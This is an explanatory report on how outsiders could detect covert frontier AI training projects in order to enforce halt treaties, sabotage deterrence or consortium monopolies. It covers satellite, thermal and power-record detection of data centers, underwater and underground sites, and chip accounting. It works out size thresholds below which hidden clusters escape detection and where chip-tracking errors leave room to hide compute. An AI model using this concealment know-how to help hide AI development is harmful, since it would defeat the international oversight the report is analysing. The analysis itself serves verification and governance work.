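# Can Dangerous AI Projects Be Detected? What Halt Treaties, Sabotage Deterrence and Consortium Monopolies Assume

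## What do halt treaties, sabotage deterrence and consortium monopolies need to observe?

The most capable AI systems are built in very large computing projects. A *frontier project* is an effort to build AI at or beyond the most capable level that exists. It is a *covert project* if its owner hides its existence or real purpose from other states. People who think some frontier projects are too dangerous to go ahead have proposed ways of stopping them, from treaties to sabotage. These proposals assume that someone outside the project will notice it in time. How safe that assumption is depends first on what there is to notice.

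### Why AI looked like something one could police

An AI model is a huge collection of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model does its job well. Researchers measure how much computing went into a training run by counting its arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros). A single top-end AI chip of that period would have needed roughly a thousand years to do that many operations. OpenAI used about 20,000 older chips for around three months.

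The chips divide the work and have to keep exchanging intermediate results. This goes fastest over short cables, so developers usually put the chips together on one campus. The electricity ends up as heat, so the campus also needs a lot of cooling machinery. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest as of November. Amazon owns the campus and Anthropic uses it. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), compared with the city of San Diego's average of about 800 MW.

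*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses these physical facts to argue that governments can control chips more easily than data, algorithms or finished models, which are easy to copy. A large cluster of chips is detectable, its owner can keep people from using it, and its computing power is easy to measure. Very few firms can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines. Writers often compare chips to enriched uranium for this reason.

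Some evidence suggests that AI data centers can be detected. Epoch AI finds them using news reports, satellite images, building permits and company statements, without spies or a right of inspection. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its database covered about 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. In late 2025 Epoch AI had put the figure at about 15%. But most of the data centers' owners were not hiding anything, and some had announced their sites to the press. The 46% measures how visible AI data centers are by default, and finding one that a state wants to keep secret is much harder.

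### From chips to power to training compute

Data centers hold many kinds of chip, so analysts usually measure a site's total computing capacity in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (introduced in 2022) that would match it. Epoch AI calculates this number by dividing the site's peak speed by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the H100's rated peak for 8-bit arithmetic. To the best of Epoch's knowledge, most frontier training runs use this low-precision format.

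Epoch AI dates the first known site of 100,000 H100s to September 2024, when it was the largest in the world. The record size has doubled about every seven months since.

Patel and Nishball estimate the power needed for 100,000 chips by adding up the components. Each chip draws 700 watts, and the rest of the server (ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies) adds about 575 watts per chip, so the servers need 127.5 MW. Storage, switches and other equipment add roughly another 10%, which makes 140 MW, and Patel and Nishball give the total as about 150 MW. So 130 to 150 MW is a reasonable range for the computing equipment, or "IT power". Epoch's default multipliers for cooling and electrical losses, 1.2 to 1.4, bring the whole facility to something like 170 to 210 MW. At $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the figure in Epoch's cost model, the cost would be between $5 billion and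 $6 billion.

The training compute from 100 days of work is then:

100,000 chips × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The 0.35 is utilization, the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that they reach in practice. They fall short because they spend much of their time waiting for data, for each other or for repairs. The calculation also assumes that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and all work on the same run. Using 16-bit arithmetic halves the peak speed, and Patel and Nishball report 40% utilization for it, so the result drops to about 3.4 × 10²⁶.

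Either way, this is a frontier-sized run by public standards. The 8-bit figure is 28 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and slightly above the largest training run on public record, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But Grok 4 dates from mid-2025, and Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, so the biggest runs today are probably several times larger than any on record. The method can be checked against Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which estimates that 10 gigawatts would yield 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days at 30% utilization. That is 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP per gigawatt, compared with about 4 × 10²⁷ from the H100 numbers, and newer chips could account for the difference.

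Estimating computing power from electrical power is less reliable than the reverse. New Carlisle has more electrical power than any other known site, at 1,037 MW, but Epoch AI credits Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI data center in Memphis, with more computing power. It estimates that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.11 million H100s on 946 MW, compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle. The two sites use different chips, and an observer who knew only a site's electrical power could overestimate its computing power by about half by guessing the wrong chip.

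### Three ways to stop a project

A *halt treaty* is an international agreement that forbids AI development beyond a set limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft of one. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above a *compute threshold* (the amount of computing above which a rule forbids or monitors AI work) and restricts research into better algorithms. Members would look for violations and respond to them, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and going as far as disrupting the project.

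*Sabotage deterrence* needs no signed agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each state watches its rivals and sabotages any bid for AI dominance, preferably by hacking but by attacking data centers if necessary. Because every state expects this, none makes such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the situation between the major AI powers.

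Under a *consortium monopoly*, one multinational project may build frontier AI and nobody else may. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention the idea as a "CERN for AI" (after the European physics laboratory) and liken it to the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. The member governments would presumably have to enforce the monopoly and deal with anyone who built a rival. This is much the same policing job as under a halt treaty, complicated by the fact that they would be running a frontier project themselves. A halt could also turn into a consortium. Scher and colleagues suggest that a globally monitored development project might be one of the conditions for lifting their ban.

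### Existence, use, capability, intent

"Detecting a dangerous AI project" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

The first thing to observe is that a facility exists. Researchers disagree about how easy this is. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellite imagery makes undeclared data centers easy to detect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track chips through the supply chain, partly because they think secret data centers may be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden capacity is the part of enforcement that fails first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because searching for a gigawatt campus is very different from searching for a few racks of servers. But a policy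 that has to catch both can't rely on satellite imagery alone.

Monitors also need to observe what a facility is used for. The same chips can train a new model or run finished ones for paying customers, and the two uses look alike from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking that known data centers do what their owners declare from making sure that no one has hidden data centers. The two goals require different tools, since an inspector can put a power meter only on a building she knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the measures focus more on ensuring compliance at monitored sites than on finding unmonitored ones. A ban on research, as opposed to training, would also require detecting work that may leave little trace in any building. *Verifying Restrictions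 on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways of checking such a ban and has a separate category for covert projects.

Capability, meaning what the AI can do, is even harder to observe. Training compute is a rough proxy for it. Scher and Thiergart discuss how one state could test another's model and verify that it was testing the right one, but this requires the owner's consent, and they warn that the science of such evaluations is young. For a covert project, outsiders would have to rely on indirect signs.

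No sensor can detect intent, meaning what the owner plans to do with the result. Two governments could run identical training jobs in identical data centers, one hoping to sell software and the other to disarm its neighbors, and either could change its plans without changing its hardware.

The table sets out which of these each proposal depends on. The entries follow from what each one treats as a violation.

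| | Existence | Use | Capability | Intent | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt treaty | Yes, for every site able to break the limit | Yes | Little; the FLOP limit stands in for it | No | Before the forbidden training run ends |
| Sabotage deterrence | Yes, for rivals' major projects | Yes, to spare ordinary services | Yes | Yes | While sabotage can still set the project back |
| Consortium monopoly | Yes, for any rival anywhere | Yes | Yes, compared with the consortium's own AI | Little | Before the rival catches up |

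Inspectors for a halt treaty have the simplest question to answer, which is whether a training run exceeded a FLOP limit. Scher and colleagues chose this kind of limit because nobody can reliably predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and a run above it is a breach whatever its owner intended. Their limit is 10²⁴ FLOP. The 100,000 H100s in the worked example would pass it in about four hours, and fewer than 200 H100s would reach it in 100 days, so inspectors would have to look for projects hundreds of times smaller than a frontier run.

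MAIM has nearly the opposite requirements. A state that worries only about a bid for dominance can probably ignore a cluster of 200 chips, at least while dominance requires a giant data center. But it has to judge a rival's progress and intentions, which are the two things hardest to see from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize part of this difficulty. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that nobody attacks a data center that only serves consumers.

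How soon the consortium must detect a rival depends on its lead. It can tolerate discovering a rival late if it is two years ahead of everyone else, but with a lead of three months it is nearly as vulnerable to an undetected project as a halt treaty is.

### Misses, false alarms and warning time

A government watching a large building go up in another country can make two kinds of error. A *false negative* is a covert project that observers miss, for example because they take the building for a warehouse. A *false positive* is permitted activity that observers take for a covert project, for example because they misread an ordinary cloud data center. Analysts can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, but only better evidence reduces both. The relative harm of the two errors depends on the proposal. A false positive might lead to an awkward inspection under a halt treaty,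 but under MAIM it could lead to an attack on servers that run a chatbot.

Detection has to be early as well as correct. *Warning time* is the interval between detecting a project and the point at which it is too late to stop it. If the project in the example takes two years to build, which is about what Epoch AI gives for a gigawatt-scale site, and then trains for 100 days, the model is finished about 27 months after construction starts. If it is too late once training ends, analysts who recognize the site after one year have 15 months of warning. If they recognize it only when training starts, they have 100 days to convince their own leaders, bring allies along and do something effective.

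If the state instead uses a data center that it already has and that everybody knows about, satellites would show nothing new. The whole project would last 100 days, and the warning would begin only when someone worked out that the chips were being used for something else.

Scher and colleagues discuss this worry in terms of breakout time, the time a state would need to build the forbidden AI once it decided to break the agreement. They estimate that breakout might take a decade or more if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the factories that make them. They decided against asking for that because people would also lose the AI services they already use. Their draft leaves the chips running and relies on monitoring and the will to act quickly to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

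## How small can a hidden data center be before satellites and power records miss it?

Once analysts know where a data center is, they can learn a lot about it from public images and documents. Finding one that nobody has mentioned is harder and far less studied. Most claims about how large a site must be for satellites to detect it rest on studies of data centers whose locations the researchers already knew.

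### Measuring a data center from above

Epoch AI's researchers usually learn of a new site from written sources before searching for it in satellite images. For instance, they first learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. Once they knew the county, they searched images of it and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognized the buildings there because they matched an Amazon data center in Indiana.

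Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, usually rectangular boxes with fans on top; neat rows of backup generators along the walls; and a nearby substation, where high-voltage power comes in. A large building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US policy research group. But these features aren't always visible. In hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors, and Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, though it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

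Because the electricity ends up as heat, cooling is also the best clue to a site's power. In a very sharp image of a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch had already used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to fit a formula relating the number and size of a unit's fans to the heat it can remove. For the seven towers, the formula gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW each.

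A permit for the site lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which allows a check. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons per minute can carry away 4,396 watts of heat:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%.

The computers produce most of this heat, and power supplies and lighting add some. The cooling capacity should therefore lie between the IT power and the power of the whole facility. With Epoch AI's multiplier of 1.2 for Google facilities, this building's IT power is between about 175 and 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page, last updated in September 2026, gives 237 MW for the whole site.

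Images cannot help with the last step, which is estimating the site's chips from its power. Epoch AI infers the chips from what Google owned when each part of the site opened, allowing three months between sale and installation. For Omaha, it estimates a mix of four types of Google's own chips with the computing power of 199,000 H100s.

The Omaha example makes the method look more accurate than it is. The product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be double or half what the formula predicts. Epoch AI's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the other figures it had for comparison, but it had tuned the formula partly on those figures. It thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling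 towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Errors like these are mostly tolerable when the goal is to stop a frontier project, because a government that thinks a secret 200 MW site is 280 MW still knows the site exists.

### What construction and heat add

Large data centers take a year or more to build, and construction is easier to see than anything that happens afterwards. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free and frequent images that show cleared land and new roofs, though at 10 meters per pixel they are too coarse for counting cooling fans.

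FAS followed a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, this way. The developer, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before supports this. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Outsiders could therefore tell that the company had overstated its progress. But the earliest image in the series, from May 2024, shows only two fenced construction yards between a power station and a housing development. An analyst with no other information would have had little reason to suspect a data center, so the five months between that image and the announcement would not have counted as warning time.

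Satellite images show less of a data center once the roof is on, but turning fans are one sign that it is running. Satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves colored smudges in the image. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* infers from these smudges that one building at a Virginia site is operating.

Heat can also reveal a data center. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay in a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips inside never stop. Commercial thermal images have since become much sharper. SatVu (2025), a company that sells them, published one of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5 meters per pixel. SatVu says the image clearly shows which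 parts of the site were active and which were dormant. But the data center belongs to a bitcoin mining company, and its chillers and transformers give off the same sort of heat as those at an AI site. FAS still lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research.

Using methods like these, Epoch AI has cataloged 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Its coverage has risen from 15% to about 46% since November 2025, when 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that the group was expanding its search. The 15% therefore probably reflected how many places a small team had checked as much as how visible the sites were. The same is probably true of the half still missing, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest. It warns that the many sites under 100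 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

### Recognizing a data center and searching for one

FAS doubts that satellite images are much good for finding data centers whose location isn't already known. It argues that even very large ones might look too generic to pick out, and that automated detection is still mostly conceptual. Two experiments give some idea of what software can do.

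In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published the first, a classifier that judges from satellite images whether a building is a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster. This is the main evidence for the claim that satellites reliably detect data centers down to about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

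This is thin evidence, because a classifier that caught half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range, and 10 MW is only a round number above the gap. The strength of the evidence for large sites depends on how many Clymer tested, which Koopmanschap and Barten don't report. A perfect score on 20 sites would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 14% (at 95% confidence). Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis. They think it shows that detection is possible at that scale, and that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort or by intelligence agencies.

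They also give no false positive rate, which matters at least as much in a search as the number of data centers missed. Suppose a country has 100,000 large commercial and industrial buildings, and ten of them are hidden data centers. A classifier that finds all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the others produces about 1,010 addresses, of which 99% are wrong. At a false positive rate of 5%, the list grows to about 5,000. Someone then has to check each address by other means. A perfect record on large data centers shows that the classifier can recognize them, but without a false positive rate we can't tell whether anyone could use it to search a country.

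*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. It used 18,756 satellite images of infrastructure on all seven continents, at 10 meters per pixel, and had several image-recognition models sort them into types such as airports, power plants and data centers. To test the models on new areas, the study took training and test images from separate blocks of land 200 km across. The best model scored 77.6% on data centers, higher than on any other type except airports and train stations. This F1 score combines the share of real data centers that the model found with the share of its "data center" answers that were right. If the two shares were equal, the model missed more than one in five data centers, and more than one in five of its "data center" answers were wrong.

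A real search would be harder than this because every image was centered on a known piece of infrastructure, and the alternatives were sites such as solar farms and wastewater plants, with no plain warehouses or office blocks. But sharper images would probably help a lot, since at 10 meters per pixel one of the Omaha fans is smaller than a pixel. Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the volunteer-made map that supplied the labels.

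Satellite images seem most useful for deciding where to look more closely. Baker and colleagues expect them to help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses satellite images to check what states have told it about their nuclear facilities and to plan its inspections.

### From 100,000 chips to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten examine which visible signs of a data center remain as the site gets smaller. The table follows their analysis and uses their rounded figure of 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent for power. The training compute figures are based on the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for 100,000 H100s.

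| H100-equivalents | Power | Training compute in 100 days | What shows outside | Without concealment | With concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | A campus with very large cooling plant | Detectable | Hard to hide, but observers can't fully rule it out |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | Mostly detectable | Observers can't rule it out |
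| 1,000 | About 1 MW | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | Nothing distinctive | Not feasible from images | Not feasible from images |

The site in Chester, Virginia, gives a sense of how large these sites get. According to Epoch AI, it has 88,000 H100-equivalents and 82 MW of IT power, and cost $3.1 billion. The owner has started on a third building. Epoch AI thinks the massive chillers that such sites need are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, though not necessarily impossible. Chip records give a separate, rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

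10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, smaller than many supermarkets, but their cooling would make the building stand out. A building that small rarely needs cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten find them on 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters and only 3% of the rest. That 3% is still a lot of buildings, but many of them have compact rooftop units, whereas a data center of this size would need tall towers on the ground.

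At 1,000 H100-equivalents, a data center no longer has cooling towers. Manufacturers' standard designs for a 1 MW data center use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes that sit on the roof or beside the building. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices have the same ones, so an analyst looking at the building would have no particular reason to think it was a data center. At 100 H100-equivalents, the data center fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling units are of a type found on 43% of US commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft get sharper pictures than satellites, but they too see only the outside, and they need access to the other country's airspace.

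These steps describe what an analyst could recognize in a good image of the right building. The sites that outside researchers actually find are larger. FAS limits its advice to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings, and the smallest in Epoch AI's database are a little under 50 MW. For people with only commercial images and no tip about where to look, about 50 to 100 MW is probably a more realistic limit than 10 MW. Intelligence agencies have better sensors and more analysts, and may do considerably better.

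How much small sites matter depends on the rule being enforced. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a ceiling on training compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A 100-day run would need about 170,000 H100-equivalents to reach 10²⁷. Spreading the run over a year would cut that to around 46,000, but a site that size would still be conspicuous. Reaching 10²⁴ would take fewer than 200, which would fit in two containers. Satellites can therefore help a lot in enforcing the loosest of these ceilings, but very little in enforcing the strictest, which Scher and colleagues propose.

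The amount of computing each megawatt supports is also rising. At Omaha today, 10 MW of IT power supports about 8,400 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW, or about 23,000 per 10 MW. If 10 MW is the smallest building satellites can spot, the amount of computing that fits below that limit will have nearly tripled in two years.

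### Electricity records

A data center that looks like an ordinary building may still have an unusual pattern of electricity use. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center's demand is high and nearly constant. An inspector with access to a utility's records could search for customers with that pattern.

Many other facilities run around the clock, including aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges. Large hospitals and university campuses can look similar in power records. Cryptocurrency mines are an especially close match because they are also buildings full of computers that run constantly. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US Energy Information Administration count of 137 such mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The average is 75 MW, enough for a cluster almost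 as large as the Chester site, and the largest mines reach 500 MW.

Anyone searching for a hidden data center would also have to distinguish it from other data centers. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, probably an undercount because they lacked data on many company-owned and Chinese sites. They estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 MW, the size of a 100-chip cluster. A data center that small is also hard to tell apart from ordinary business electricity customers, and the United States alone has millions of those with similar steady loads.

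Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power records as independent, so that combining them narrows the list of suspects more than either would alone. In the example of the 1,000 wrongly flagged buildings, if only one in 20 also had a large constant load, 50 false leads would remain, which inspectors could plausibly visit. But the two sources are only partly independent. A building has large chillers because it uses a lot of power, so the cold stores and factories that fool the image classifier will often have suspicious electricity bills too.

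Access to power records is a bigger limitation. Members of a halt treaty could agree to make utilities hand over their records. A state that practices sabotage deterrence can't expect its rival's power companies to cooperate, so it would have to steal the data.

The records also leave out electricity that a site generates for itself, as some of the biggest AI campuses now do. Large on-site power plants are at least visible from the air. At the Colossus data center in Memphis, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from a chartered plane in April 2025 showed 35. After complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and FAS counted 12 in an image from October. However, the location of Colossus was already public, so the photographers knew where to look.

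### Under water and under ground

Some people worry that a state could put a data center where satellites can't see it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents could take place on the seabed. Existing underwater data centers are tiny by comparison. Microsoft's largest held 864 servers and drew 240 kilowatts, and the company formally ended the project in 2024. A cluster big enough for the training run would need 75 to 100 sealed capsules of 2 MW each, and nobody has verifiably deployed even one capsule that powerful.

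Powering and cooling a data center on the seabed is manageable, since submarine cables already carry gigawatts and cold seawater is an excellent coolant. The main obstacle is maintenance. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected interruptions stopped the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures grow in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. Common repairs involve unplugging, cleaning or swapping a part, which no one can do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-resourced state could build and run such a data center, at great cost and with long delays, and that it would make sense only if secrecy were the main aim.

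The study suggests that an underwater cluster could be hard to find once it was running. Satellites would probably not detect its heat except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 km, often inside the other state's territorial sea, and many other installations produce the same hum. Construction would be much easier to notice because it would require specialized shipyards and some of the world's 60 or so cable-laying ships, and observers can track both. Repairs would also keep bringing ships back to the same spot. According to the study, monitors who watched the shipyards and the cable fleet would be much more likely to catch such a project than to miss it, and a covert project is more likely to be underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building.

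There is much less evidence about those. Teague and colleagues expect both to be harder to notice during construction than the underwater version, but easier to detect in operation. Governments already use seismic and other geophysical sensors to look for underground construction, and Scher and Thiergart suggest applying them to data centers. The sensors have to be near the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten class them as a way to confirm a suspicion about a particular place, not to search a country. They don't estimate the smallest underground site that the sensors could find. An underground cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would still need around 100 MW of electricity and have to shed the same amount of heat, so it is unlikely to be invisible, but this argument from physics doesn't give a detection rate.

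Satellites also can't show whether a declared data center contains more computing than its owner declared. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors verify a facility's design information, another practice borrowed from the IAEA, so that nobody can build hidden rooms for an undeclared cluster.

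## Can chip records and human sources reveal compute that no one has declared?

Every hidden data center contains chips that somebody made and sold. Monitors can therefore count the chips produced, subtract those they can locate, and treat the remainder as the most that anyone could be hiding. This can put an upper bound on the size of a hidden project without anyone finding the building.

### Counting the missing chips

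Koopmanschap and Barten do the calculation with Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025. Manufacturers had produced 20.2 million AI chips, and Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies:

20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million

Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to Chinese owners as a group. The other 3.4 million or so belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

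The figures given in "chips" are almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are roughly 25% of the world's total and that Chinese companies own just over 5%, and both statements fit a total of 20.2 million. The number of physical chips is about the same, since Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) says the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025. The unit still matters to anyone looking for missing chips, because an Nvidia A100 from 2020 counts as about a third of an H100 in Epoch AI's data. A million missing H100-equivalents could therefore be more than three million old chips or fewer than half a million new ones.

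Epoch AI traces Nvidia's chips to their owners by starting from Nvidia's statements that its largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. It divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what some of the customers say they spend on equipment. This shows roughly how many chips Microsoft has bought, but not where they are. The number of untraced chips therefore depends heavily on which chips one is willing to count as traced.

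| Subtracted from the 20.2 million | Left over (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Chips in data centers that Epoch AI had located (15%) | About 17 million |
| Chips that Epoch AI had traced to a named company | 4.5 million |
| The same, plus chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect someone could trace | Around 1 million |

Nearly all of the 17 million are presumably in ordinary data centers that Epoch AI hadn't yet covered. But a government could run a covert project on a well-known company's chips, which would be among the 15.7 million. The limit of one million holds only if the known owners aren't hiding anything, and inspectors could check that only where a treaty let them see the chips.

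Subtracting one large number from another also magnifies small errors. A 1% error in the total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents. That much compute is twice the size of the cluster in the earlier worked example, and enough to reach even the loosest proposed ceiling, 10²⁷ FLOP, in under 100 days. A 5% error is as large as the entire one million left after the subtraction.

The real errors are probably larger than that. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. Its figures for Nvidia are more precise, but still too imprecise for this purpose. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 681,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2024, with an interval from 580,000 to 797,000, so the uncertainty about one product line in one quarter is about 200,000 chips. Some of these errors cancel out in the total, but others don't, because many of the estimates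 rest on the same few company disclosures. Inspectors with access to Nvidia's and TSMC's records would estimate production far more accurately, but they would still have the harder job of finding out where the chips went.

The 20.2 million figure is also a year old. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate the total would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026, and a 1% error would be half a million. Epoch AI has since located a larger share of the chips, but the amount it hasn't located has probably grown.

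### Why new chips are easier to track than old ones

Very few companies can make advanced chips, because the work is close to physical limits. The smallest structures on a chip are approaching the size of individual atoms, and the ASML machines that print them weigh 165 tons. Most chip designers, including Nvidia and Google, send their designs to TSMC to be manufactured. TSMC also joins each processor to its high-bandwidth memory, which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron.

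Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore register nearly every new AI chip. They could also check one company's records against another's. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* works out how much memory, packaging and silicon different AI chips use, so a factory that reported too few finished chips would seem to be using more memory than those chips need.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors follow each chip from fabrication to its installation in a monitored data center. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else and would stop production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient today, since nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips. It would also work about as well against small clusters as large ones, because inspectors would track each chip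 individually. However, their analysis leaves out legal and commercial obstacles and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Existing chips have passed through server makers, distributors, cloud companies and resellers, often without anyone keeping a central record. In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was still recommending that the US government require notification when controlled chips are exported, re-exported or transferred to a new owner. CNAS (2025) thought this would make the chips much easier to track.

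A halt treaty would therefore have to begin with a search for old chips. Scher and colleagues propose finding them through a combination of supply chain records, mandatory reporting, power data, intelligence and surprise inspections. Their draft treaty bans keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If the records missed 1% of chips, the missing chips could form more than 12,000 clusters of that size.

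If factories kept producing tracked chips at the current rate, the untracked ones would soon matter less. The computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI finds that developers typically stop training frontier models on a chip about four years after its release. But they stop because better chips become available. The draft by Scher and colleagues would cap chip production. If the caps kept better chips off the market, the old ones would stay useful for as long as they worked.

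### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so smuggling shows how well a government can track chips after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's total and about a third of China's.

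In the largest prosecution, the US Justice Department indicted several employees of the American server maker Supermicro for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips through a front company. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s, which is more than enough for the cluster in the worked example. The indictment specifically traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, but it alleges that most of the front company's orders went there. Other cases are much smaller. One plea deal covers 1,776 H100s, and another case involves 400 A100s.

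The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is an example of chip accounting on a small scale. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centers. The difference is 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents. These chips may be in China or at legitimate sites that Nvidia didn't check. Even though the manufacturer was counting the chips of a single customer, the count didn't establish whether any had been smuggled. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the US government has since opened an investigation into Megaspeed.

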